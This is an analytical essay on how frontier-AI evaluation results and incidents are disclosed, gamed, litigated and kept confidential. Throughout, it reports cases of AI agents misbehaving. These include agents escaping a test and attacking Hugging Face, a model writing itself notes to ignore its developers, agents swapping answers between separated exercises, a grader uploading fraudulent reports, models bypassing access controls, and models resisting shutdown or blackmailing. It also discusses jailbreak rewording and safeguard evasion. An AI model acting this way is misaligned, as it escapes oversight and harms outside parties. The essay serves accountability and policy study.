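Critics could check for this by comparing a company's effort on its danger tests with its effort on the benchmarks it uses for marketing. If it gave the model ten tries and the best available tools in the marketing tests, but one try with ordinary tools in the danger tests, the lower danger score would mean little. This comparison requires the elicitation details that all three reports left incomplete. Publishing scores without methods therefore gives companies a reason to test badly, which critics could detect if the methods were published too.

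### Figures that behave more like pollution

Other figures fit premise 3 better, although companies can still distort them. A company has no commercial reason to want these figures high, and the obvious way to improve them is to become safer.

| Figure | How a company could really improve it | How it could improve with no gain in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Pounds of a chemical released | Capture or replace the chemical | Reclassify waste, or drop below the reporting threshold |
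| Dangerous-capability score | Make the model less able | Test less hard |
| Safeguard failure rate | Strengthen the safeguards | Use easier requests or less skilled attackers |
| Number of incidents | Contain and supervise agents better | Look for incidents less often, or define them more narrowly |

A safeguard failure rate, the share of forbidden requests that a model answers, depends on who is asking. In the invented evaluation, the rate was 4% for plain requests and 35% once a tester had found the right wording, and a company could truthfully publish either. Even the higher figure is a lower bound, as Bowen and colleagues point out, because people keep inventing new ways round safeguards.

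A developer can also cut a model's failure rate by making it refuse more requests of every kind, including ordinary questions from biologists. Readers would therefore need both the pre-mitigation result and the refusal rate for harmless requests.

The fairest comparison would come from one outside team that spent the same number of hours attacking every company's model. The team would need full and similar access to each model, which Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators often lack.

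Incidents are events in which a model did something harmful or unauthorised outside a harmless exercise. They resemble pollution more than any test score does, because they have already happened and no company boasts about them. But a company can report only the incidents it notices. Suppose a developer's agents cause 100 incidents in a year and its monitoring catches 20% of them, so it reports 20. The next year it halves the true number to 50 and improves its monitoring to catch 80%. It now reports 40 incidents, twice as many as before, even though half as many occurred.

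*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and other evaluators told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. The monitors can also fail. On 6 October 2026, one of the AI models that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

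A company that runs ten times as many agents as its rival will also probably have more incidents, even if it takes equal care. Incidents per million hours of agent activity would be a fairer measure than a raw count, if companies published the hours and agreed on what an incident was. OpenAI's Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, told Axios in September that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards.

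### Who can punish a bad result

Customers care most about failures that hurt them. A bank might drop a model that leaks its records, but it has little commercial reason to drop one that could help a stranger grow a virus, because the harm would fall on other people. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's customers could keep using its products as before.

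Investors have even less chance to react in public. Several leading developers are privately held, so they have no public share price to fall when a bad result comes out. Large private investors can ask for results in confidence, so they may learn little from publication. Some other developers belong to huge listed companies. A loss of $1 billion is 0.05% of the value of a company worth $2 trillion, too small to distinguish from the daily movement of its shares. The kind of study that detected a market reaction to toxic releases would probably detect none here, even if investors did care.

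Staff have more power, because skilled researchers are scarce and rivals want to hire them. *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee announced his resignation in *The Atlantic* in early October 2026, calling the company's current path "unacceptable". Employees often know about bad results before the public does, but publication can still show them that other people regard a result as serious, and let them discuss it without breaking a confidence. However, a company may become less careful if its most worried employees leave.

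Journalists used the Toxics Release Inventory to publish lists of the worst polluters. They cannot easily rank AI developers by evaluation scores, because the scores lack a common unit. A virology benchmark result is also less newsworthy than an agent breaking into a company. The press therefore puts more pressure on developers over incidents than over test results, even when a test result gives the earlier warning.

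Campaigners who lobby lawmakers report something similar. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay by a campaigner at ControlAI, argues that warnings of extinction from leading experts are more useful than "decontextualised technical results". When the group does use test results, it tends to pick Palisade's report of models resisting shutdown or Anthropic's finding that models resorted to blackmail, both of which describe behaviour anyone can understand. The essay is not neutral evidence, because it is hostile to evaluation organisations in general, but a campaign group has good reason to notice which results persuade people.

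If pollution disclosure is a guide, lawmakers matter most, because American states probably did more than residents or shareholders to make factories cleaner in response to the published figures. Lawmakers can't react to an individual result as fast as a journalist or an employee can, but they can set a standard that gives later results a clear meaning.

### How companies responded to published findings

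The broadest evidence on premise 4 comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026. It covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, containing 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. From these, the researchers picked out 211 adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that might pose a credible hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks.

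Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company publicly described a particular remedy, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and attributed it to the finding. The study documented some use in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

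These numbers suggest that publication alone is not enough to make developers respond. They probably overstate how often companies ignored a finding, because a developer that quietly fixed a fault would count as not having responded. Developers have reasons to keep quiet, since admitting that an outsider found a serious fault could help a plaintiff. The study covers only published evaluations, so it cannot show whether companies respond more to findings they receive in confidence. It does show that the public usually can't tell whether anyone has fixed a published fault. The researchers recommend formal duties to respond, repair and verify, modelled on the oversight of food, drugs and transport.

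Voluntary promises have a patchy record too. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House, including to test their models before release and report publicly on them. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), using only behaviour the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was about 50%. The average for protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to run a model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

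A low score on that scale could mean that a company had done nothing or that it had done something and not told anyone. A company could plausibly say that it has to keep its security measures for model weights secret. A high score doesn't show that a company is safe, because a company can be relatively open and still run dangerous tests badly. OpenAI led the table in 2025, and the following summer its agents attacked Hugging Face.

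In 2025 several companies also released models before publishing a safety report, or without publishing one at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a short model report weeks later. The fuller report that the STREAM reviewers used came out on 27 June. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a separate report, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July but didn't publish a safety report until August.

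Researchers at rival companies publicly criticised xAI, and 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking an international commitment. The criticism may have hastened xAI's report, but it came too late to affect either release, and neither company had to withdraw its model. California legislators made the more lasting change with SB 53, which since January 2026 has required large developers to publish a report by the day of release. This fits the evidence on pollution, where publicity probably worked mostly through governments.

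### Developers publish their agents' misconduct

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began to publish incidents systematically. It released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026 with six cases. In one, an unreleased model added instructions to its own notes telling it to ignore its developers' messages. In another, agents used an internal software store as a message board to swap answers between training exercises that OpenAI meant to keep separate.

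Fried and Sabin (2026) explain in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case for review, and that an employee who wants to publish but is overruled can appeal to senior leaders. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, usually those with outside victims, take longer. The public can therefore wait longest to learn of the cases most likely to matter to it, though victims may need that time to repair their systems.

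The deadlines also have no effect on incidents that OpenAI has not noticed. By 16 October its page listed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June, and the company had discovered or disclosed most of those only months later. Forlini reports that the four newest cases all dated from June, and that OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one, a model got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning beforehand contained repeated questions about whether this was ethical. An automated grader did not consistently flag the behaviour.

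Anthropic published its own report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, on 9 October. Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

OpenAI also reported blocking its models from the live internet during training and evaluation and extending its monitoring to all of that activity. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the state's complaint, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models from 25 September to 1 October. The Belfer researchers usually failed to find such specific, public remedies. But publicity cannot fully explain these changes, because a company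 whose agents have just attacked an outside organisation has plenty of reasons to restrict them, whether or not it publishes anything.

### What California did with the disclosures

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses OpenAI's public statements against the company in several ways, none of which a court has yet tested.

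In its complaint, the state treats OpenAI's reassurances as part of the misconduct. OpenAI had repeatedly told the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, and the state calls those statements misleading. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint also accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring that its own published Preparedness Framework called for. As evidence of poor monitoring, the state cites OpenAI's admission that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also cites other attacks that "OpenAI and third parties have identified" since July.

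The most damaging number, however, came from OpenAI's statement to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Its public page had listed 19 incidents a month earlier. The two counts may use different definitions, and OpenAI may have added cases during that month, but the public page was clearly not a full account. The higher figure became public because the state included it in a lawsuit. Other developers may conclude that what they tell an official with the power to sue will not stay confidential.

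The state also complains that OpenAI published too little. According to the Attorney General of California, OpenAI had responded to subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Voluntary disclosure let OpenAI choose which incidents to describe and how, and the state wanted what it had left out.

Whether such lawsuits discourage misconduct or candour depends on what they punish. California's main accusations are unsafe testing, misleading assurances and obstruction. OpenAI could not have escaped the first by staying silent, because Hugging Face had noticed the attack. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General also accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. A company that feared such suits would have reason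 to disclose more. Not every suit concerns evaluation results. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of their claims resemble earlier ones against Meta.

A suit by four nonprofits is more likely to discourage candour. On 12 November they asked a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business from developing models more capable than their best existing ones. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) writes that the complaint relies on the companies' own acknowledgements that they do not fully understand how their models work, and on incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. Hetzscholdt finds the safety evidence substantial but doubts that it justifies the ban. Even if the nonprofits lose, a company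 lawyer could reasonably advise against making such acknowledgements again.

The size of the penalties has a similar effect. California is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If a court instead counted a violation for each of a million people misled by a safety claim, the total would be $5 billion. Under that method, a company has much more to fear from a reassuring statement that proves false than from an incident. It might respond by making sure its statements are true or by making fewer of them.

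A company that thinks only of its legal costs will compare the cost of disclosing a failure with the expected cost of hiding it. If disclosure would cost $10 million in lawsuits and being caught in a cover-up would cost $50 million, disclosure is cheaper only when the chance of being caught is above 20%. For an attack on an outside organisation, the chance is easily above that, because the victim may well notice. It may be lower for an alarming score in an internal evaluation, since nobody outside the company would know the score existed. Liability therefore encourages companies to disclose incidents with outside victims but may discourage them from disclosing evaluation results.

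The lawsuits do not appear to have silenced OpenAI so far. It published its four newest cases the week the eight states sued, although it had probably prepared them beforehand. The California suit is also too recent to have shown its effect. A legal duty to report would change developers' incentives, because hiding a result would itself be a violation. SB 53 already imposes such a duty for critical incidents, but the reports go to a state office and the public sees only anonymised summaries.

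## What publication can give to an attacker

Anyone can read a public report, including people who want to misuse the model it describes. Publishing an evaluation result could therefore increase the danger the testers set out to measure. Officials reportedly had this worry when they halted CAISI's public reports in June 2026.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies risks from true information partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific details that someone can use directly, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop alone. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough, because others learn that their own efforts may succeed. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something that is already public. Attackers have many possible ways to do harm and must search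 for an effective one, and a warning can shorten that search.

The invented evaluation of laboratory help contains an example of each. The exact rewording that raised the number of forbidden answers from 4 to 35 is a data hazard, because anyone can paste it into the model. Knowing that some rewording works is an idea hazard, though a small one, since most attackers would try rewording anyway. The finding that the model is good at rescuing failed experiments is an attention hazard, because it might lead someone to ask the model for help even though it contains no biological information.

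Secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an adversary infers that the secret is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### What each part of a result adds

An attacker can use a detailed description of the threat to decide where to spend time and money, because it ranks the obstacles and identifies those an AI model could remove. A broad description adds almost nothing, since everyone knows that untrained people struggle with laboratory work. Bostrom's warning about attention applies strongly here, because the better defenders are at identifying their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker.

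Tasks published with their answers can amount to instructions. The danger is greatest when testers use the real problem rather than a harmless stand-in, such as the yeast cultures and food dyes in the invented test. Transcripts of a model helping with real dangerous work are at least as sensitive, because they record the help step by step.

Elicitation methods are awkward to publish because the effort that makes a test credible also makes the model more useful to a criminal. Anyone with the tooling that made GPT-4 Turbo much better at exploiting software flaws could get the same improvement. But readers can judge much of the testers' effort from a description of how many attempts and what kinds of tools the model had, and how long the team worked on it. Publishing the working software would also help readers repeat the test, but it would help attackers who could not have built it themselves.

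Of the findings a report might publish, a safeguard weakness takes the least skill to use. It is also the easiest for a developer to make obsolete, provided the model runs on the developer's own servers.

A bare score gives an attacker the least. It contains no instructions, though it may show which model to choose. When AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network, criminals learned that such an attack was feasible. But OpenAI's warning about Astra had already suggested this, and a criminal would still have to get past the safeguards that AISI had switched off.

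Scores can become more useful to attackers in combination. Suppose three companies publish how many dangerous tasks their models can do and how often the models answer forbidden requests:

| Invented model | Dangerous tasks it can do | Forbidden requests it answers | Requests that yield useful help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 2% | 1.6% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| C | 10% | 90% | 9% |

The last column multiplies the other two, which assumes that they are independent. An attacker who saw only the capability scores would choose A, one who saw only the failure rates would choose C, and one who saw both would choose B. Customers and lawmakers need the same two columns to see which company is being careless, so the fairest public comparison would also help criminals choose a model. It would mostly save them time, since they could find B by trying all three models.

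### Leaked test questions

A leaked test question can do harm even if no attacker ever reads it. Bostrom's examples of useful ignorance include measuring placebo effects and creating mental challenges for study. An AI evaluation also depends on ignorance, because it measures ability only if the model has not seen the answers.

Suppose a model can solve 40% of a set of 100 questions without having seen them before, and the danger threshold is 50%. If 30 of the questions have leaked into its training data and it has memorised their answers, it scores 58%: the 30 memorised answers plus 40% of the other 70. The developer gets a false alarm and may delay a release or add safeguards that the model does not need. After a few false alarms, its staff may start to doubt real alarms.

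A leaked list of forbidden test requests can cause the more dangerous error, which is to make a model look safer than it is. If a trick gets 35 of 100 listed requests past the safeguards, the developer can train the model to refuse the exact requests on the list. The model may then refuse all 100, for a published failure rate of zero, and still answer about 35% of similar requests that were not listed. The developer might have done this in good faith, treating the list as faults to repair.

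Testers can check for leaks by keeping some questions unpublished. A model that solves 80% of the published questions but only 40% of equally hard unpublished ones has probably memorised many of the answers. If the unpublished questions leak, experts have to write new ones, and results from the old and new tests can't be compared directly. A confidential report that contains the whole test also creates this risk, so an agency may be better off not receiving the full set.

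### When defenders gain more than attackers

Defenders can also use what a developer publishes. A hospital can improve its security if it learns that AI models can now break into well-built networks, and a rival developer can look for the same weakness in its own model. It is hard to tell when such benefits outweigh the help to attackers.

In 2019, AI researchers argued about how much publication helps attackers, when OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that a determined attacker could do the same.

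In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued that software flaws are an unusually favourable case for publication. How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. It gives the most help to attackers who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves, a range of skill that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

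A rough calculation shows how much publication can help people who could use a trick but would never have found it. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model. Ten could find the trick themselves, 90 could use it only if someone showed them, and 900 could not use it even with instructions. Publishing the trick raises the number of people who can use it from 10 to 100. If each of them tries once and half of the attempts succeed, the number of successful attacks rises from 5 to 50. Publication then improves security only if it leads defenders to cut the success rate to below 5% and they would not have done so otherwise.

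The size of the zone depends on what a developer publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe expect a scientific insight to help mostly skilled people who had nearly reached it themselves, and ready-made code to help people with little skill. In the example, a general description of the trick might help 20 people, while the exact wording might help all 90.

How much publication helps defenders depends on whether a good fix exists and how easily it can spread. Software makers can often write a fix within weeks and send it out automatically. Some viruses, such as HIV, have no vaccine, so knowing more about how to make them does little for defence. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from any ordinary key. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system.

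Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases. Much AI misuse exploits social habits that a software update can't fix, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. They also rejected the common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same work, because every researcher could use it. They argued that researchers should instead ask what they would want the whole field to do.

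Their conclusion fits some evaluation results better than others. A safeguard weakness in a model on the developer's own servers is like a software flaw, because the developer can repair it in one place. A weakness in a model that people have downloaded is more like the master key, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Biological results resemble the research on viruses, though a warning could still prompt a company to strengthen its safeguards or a laboratory supplier to check its customers.

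Shevlane and Dafoe also wrote about research papers that come with ideas, code and sometimes whole models, whereas a typical published evaluation result contains much less. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out other benefits of openness, such as holding laboratories to account, which is the main reason people give for publishing evaluation results. That benefit could justify a small loss of security.

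A developer already knows the results of its own tests, so the defenders who learn something from publication are outsiders. For many of them the conclusion is enough, as it was for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre after AISI's report on Astra.

### Worst-case plans for chemical plants

American regulators faced a similar conflict over chemical accidents. The Clean Air Act requires more than 15,000 industrial sites that handle large amounts of very hazardous chemicals to file risk plans. Each plan includes an "off-site consequence analysis", which estimates what a hypothetical accident, including a worst case, would do outside the site. The EPA wanted to put the plans on the internet because it had concluded from earlier disclosure laws, including the Toxics Release Inventory, that informed neighbours could push companies to become safer.

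The FBI and other security bodies objected that anyone in the world could then search anonymously for the best American target. The EPA posted the plans without the consequence analyses, but the public could still demand the missing data in electronic form under the Freedom of Information Act. The U.S. Congress' *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) blocked such requests for at least a year. During that time the government had to assess both the terrorist risk of posting the analyses online and the safety benefit of disclosing them, and then write a permanent rule.

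The evidence on both sides was indirect. The Department of Justice (2000) used recent terrorist attacks and trends in weapons of mass destruction to assess the risk. It found that certain details would help criminals choose a target or maximise the harm. The EPA relied mainly on the Toxics Release Inventory to assess the benefit. Plants that newspapers had labelled among the worst polluters later cut their emissions more than other plants did.

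This comparison is weak because a plant that makes the list in an unusually bad year will often improve the next year anyway. The EPA partly addressed this by showing that even plants with fairly low emissions made larger cuts after bad publicity. The Department of Justice and EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000) includes other objections from commenters, with the agencies' replies. Some commenters attributed the cuts in toxic releases to economics and regulation. Others pointed out that the inventory records actual, mostly legal releases, while the accident plans describe events that may never happen.

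Several commenters also complained that neither assessment had quantified the risk or the benefit. The agencies replied that they had no clear basis for estimating the probability of an accident or an attack, and did not need an estimate to decide how to release the information. Similarly, people deciding how much to publish about AI models can describe how publication might help or hurt, but they have little data on how often it does either.

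The agencies settled on supervised reading rooms. A visitor must show identification, may read the consequence analyses of up to ten sites a month, and may take notes but not photocopies. Anyone can also check online whether a possible accident could reach a given address. As of August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public access to paper copies of off-site consequence analysis information* still required at least 50 reading rooms.

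These limits allow a resident to learn about a local plant but make it very hard to compile a national list. At ten sites a month, one person would need 125 years to read about 15,000 sites. This makes it hard for a terrorist to find the deadliest target, but also for a journalist to rank the most dangerous plants, the way newspapers ranked polluters from the Toxics Release Inventory.

Few people use the rooms. According to the EPA's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information*, most visits are to the room at its headquarters, which had 36 from 2022 to 2024. The state and local agencies that the EPA contacted for an earlier filing had recorded no visits. Part of the reason may be a "Right to Know" website, which the EPA expected to make visits largely unnecessary. But the agencies' benefits assessment found that people use information more when it is easy to get, and appointments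 and identity checks make it harder to get.

Other critics thought the government had released too much. Logomasini, in *Internet, EPA and Terrorism*, argued that Congress should have prohibited anyone from posting the data, and that the rule "may well ensure Internet posting". The limit of ten sites applies to each visitor separately, so 125 people taking notes could cover every site in a year. Nobody can know whether the rule ever stopped an attack, since a terrorist who gave up for lack of information would probably leave no trace.

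### The codebreaking results of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic published one set of codebreaking results in detail and later withheld another almost completely. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described the first set, two attacks produced by the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

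Neither attack affected any system in use, so criminals could not use the published work to break one. Publication gave the people choosing new standards a reason to avoid or repair a weak candidate. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing was ideal because the world was just moving to new schemes and could still learn which ones to trust.

Publication also let outsiders check the claims. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a full attack like the one on HAWK is extremely easy to verify. The attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is harder to check because it only speeds up an attack. A machine-checked proof can help, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

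On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had been testing how well unreleased models could break codes, partly to learn what the models could do before releasing them. The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm, and they restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, were unaffected.

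This looks like a case for publishing the conclusion and keeping the method secret. Defenders need to know that they should move to the new standards quickly, and they can do so without knowing how the attack works. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own deadline from several years away to the first half of 2027. A software maker can sometimes fix a flaw with one update, but this fix requires many organisations to replace parts of their own systems. The method would remain dangerous until they had finished, and afterwards it could still expose old messages that someone had intercepted and stored.

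The announcement was still an idea hazard. Attackers learned that the weaknesses exist, that AI models can find them, and that they lie outside the post-quantum standards. A government with powerful models of its own might now begin a search that it had thought hopeless. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted part of this point when they wrote that American labs "are not the only research labs". Probably the best argument for the warning is that, if foreign labs were likely to find the weaknesses anyway, it did little harm and gave defenders time.

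The public has to take the findings largely on trust. A company could sometimes prove that it can break a scheme without revealing how, for instance by recovering a secret key that an outsider generated. This would work only if the attack were fast enough to run in full, and the companies have not said whether it is.

The lack of detail also caused confusion before the companies spoke. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two official notices from 2 December. In its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to the encryption that guards sensitive data. In a joint notice with two other federal bodies, it found no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings rattled markets, and the government and the companies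 then coordinated statements to calm people.

Bitcoin rose on 5 December from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 but had lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Its owners had reason to be nervous, because bitcoin relies on the mathematics of elliptic curves and the joint statement left open whether the weaknesses affect it. Bostrom observes that some hazards come from partial information, in which case the best response may be to provide more. Naming the affected algorithms would have reassured some people, but it would also have shown attackers exactly where to look, so the companies could reasonably accept some confusion.

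### The chatbots' attack plans

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, had to decide how much to publish about failed safeguards. In the spring of 2026 it tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling their developers. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, each chatbot produced a feasible plan for a serious attack in less than 12 hours. GAO checked the plans with experts. The safeguards responded, for example by refusing requests or suspending accounts, but GAO got round them with common techniques.

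GAO noted that the information was not new. The chatbots had assembled it into viable plans within hours, a task that might have taken a person weeks or months. This weakens a common defence of publication, that attackers can already find everything online. If much of the difficulty is in finding and combining the facts, a well-organised account of public information can also be dangerous.

FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) explains that GAO withheld the prompts and the details of the plans. These were clearly data hazards, and lawmakers did not need them to understand the result. GAO did share its findings with the companies that asked, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests, which took place about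 seven months before the report came out.

GAO also concealed which chatbot had produced which plan, but the security reason for this is weaker. All four chatbots had failed, so an attacker could try each one. The concealment mainly stopped customers from comparing the companies and spared each company from answering for its own result. Fairness is a better reason, because GAO had tested each chatbot only once, on one of two kinds of attack, which is far too little for a ranking. Anthropic objected to the comparison between models even without the names.

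The publicity could have given someone the idea of asking a chatbot for an attack plan, but the idea was hardly new. According to ABC News, authorities had already said that gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan shootings. The risk was small, and the report gave Congress evidence that did not come from the companies. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the study, was expected to lead the Senate's homeland security committee in the next Congress.

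Companies' own figures might not have revealed the problem. One company classed the responses to more than 300 of GAO's prompts as about one-third harmless answers, one-third refusals and one-third redirections towards something less harmful. None of these sounds like a failure, yet GAO still got its plan. An attacker can combine several answers that look harmless on their own, so a published failure rate per request may understate the risk.

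### When the confidential copy is the danger

Secret reports can also reach attackers through theft or a leak by an official. The Congressional Research Service's warning that central stores of model details could attract attackers seems more serious given what Anthropic's Mythos model has done. In the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an anonymous US official said it had found flaws in highly sensitive and secure government computers during a test with intelligence agencies. The systems that hold evaluation reports may be no better protected, and a state emergency office is unlikely to have the NSA's defences.

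No theft of a confidential evaluation report from a government agency has become publicly known, but the risk grows with the number of copies. If one office has a 2% chance of a serious breach each year, the chance of at least one breach in five years is about 10%. If ten offices hold the same report and their risks are independent, the chance rises to about 64%. Three American states and the European Union will soon hold confidential material, though the states will mostly have summaries.

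An agency could also use what it learns to attack others. The NSA both gathers foreign intelligence and protects American systems, and knowing about a weakness in widely used encryption would help with both. By urging everyone to adopt the new standards, it has made the weaknesses less useful to its own spies, which is some evidence that it put defence first. But Anthropic and OpenAI are not publishing exactly when they made the discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell how long the government knew before it warned them. Withholding the dates may keep useful clues from attackers, but it also shields the government from scrutiny over how long it knew.

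Officials may also overestimate the need for secrecy. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that insiders gain status and power from access to secrets and so, unsurprisingly, see publication as a threat. Bostrom adds that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders demand protection from scrutiny. A particular secret may still be justified, but both points are reasons to have someone outside the agency review its decisions.

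An agency can reduce the danger by collecting less information. To check that a developer has repaired the invented model's safeguard, an inspector could watch a new test on the developer's premises and record that the rewording now fails. The agency would not need to keep the rewording, but the inspector would have to understand the test well enough to notice if the developer had made it too easy.

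## What an agency can do with a confidential report

Inspectors and officials have to know enough to notice if a test is too easy, whether they watch the developer repeat it or read the result in a written report. Under confidential reporting, the agency may be the only reader outside the company, in which case no other outsider can catch what it misses.

An organisation's absorptive capacity is its ability to understand outside information and act on it. The idea comes from Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who argued in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) that a company's ability to profit from other people's research depends mostly on what it already knows. A company that does its own research also learns to recognise useful discoveries made elsewhere. One that stops investing in a fast-moving field may eventually fail to notice useful developments there, and hiring one expert will not help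 much if no colleague can understand the expert. If the same holds for governments, an agency that runs its own evaluations will understand a developer's report better than one that only collects reports.

A confidential report makes the public safer only if the agency completes several steps:

| Step | What the agency has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Receive | Get the important facts and keep them safe | The developer's summary leaves out the problem |
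| Understand | Work out what the result means | Nobody on the staff knows how much elicitation can change a score |
| Check | Find out whether the result is right | The agency has no access to the model, or too little time |
| Decide | Judge whether the danger calls for a response | Officials with other priorities ignore the testers |
| Act | Make the developer change something, or warn people who can | The agency has no legal power |

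One weak step can limit how often an agency responds properly, even if it does the others well. Suppose an agency completes four of the five steps 95% of the time but makes a sound decision only 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it responds properly to about 24% of alarming reports. Perfecting the four strong steps would raise that only to 30%, while doubling the success rate of the weak one would raise it to 49%. More money for testing would therefore do little for an agency whose main problem is that nobody listens to its warnings.

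### The case for telling officials and not the public

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes an early and careful case for reporting to officials. Under its scheme, developers tell the government how they train their models, what they plan to train next, what their safety tests found and what safeguards they use. Other developers and independent specialists receive the material on risks and safeguards but not the commercial details. The general public is not a recipient. Three of the ten contributors worked at Google DeepMind or did the work there, so the scheme may partly reflect what a developer would accept.

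Confidential reporting might make companies more candid. A company that reports a failure publicly gives evidence to people who might sue it and a sales argument to its rivals. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose test results could discourage some developers from testing rigorously. They suggest legal protection for companies that report and penalties for those that misreport.

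OpenAI's disclosures give some support to the argument that companies disclose more in confidence, since the company gave California's attorney general a much higher incident count than it had published. But the attorney general could issue subpoenas, so compulsion may explain the fuller answer better than confidentiality does. The state also used that answer in its lawsuit, which is what a company would fear when asked to be candid.

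An agency can also receive details that nobody should publish, such as the rewording that defeated the safeguards in the invented evaluation. It can receive results sooner, because the developer does not have to edit them for hostile or careless readers. A developer could send a raw score on the day of the test, months before release, though the summaries California requires are only quarterly. An agency may also have powers that readers of a public report lack, such as the power to take a dangerous model off the market.

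To encourage developers to take part, they would receive information from the others only if they contributed their own, and each might pay a deposit and get it back gradually for reporting in good faith. Kolt and colleagues also propose hiding a developer's name from its competitors, though they concede that readers could sometimes guess it from the tests described.

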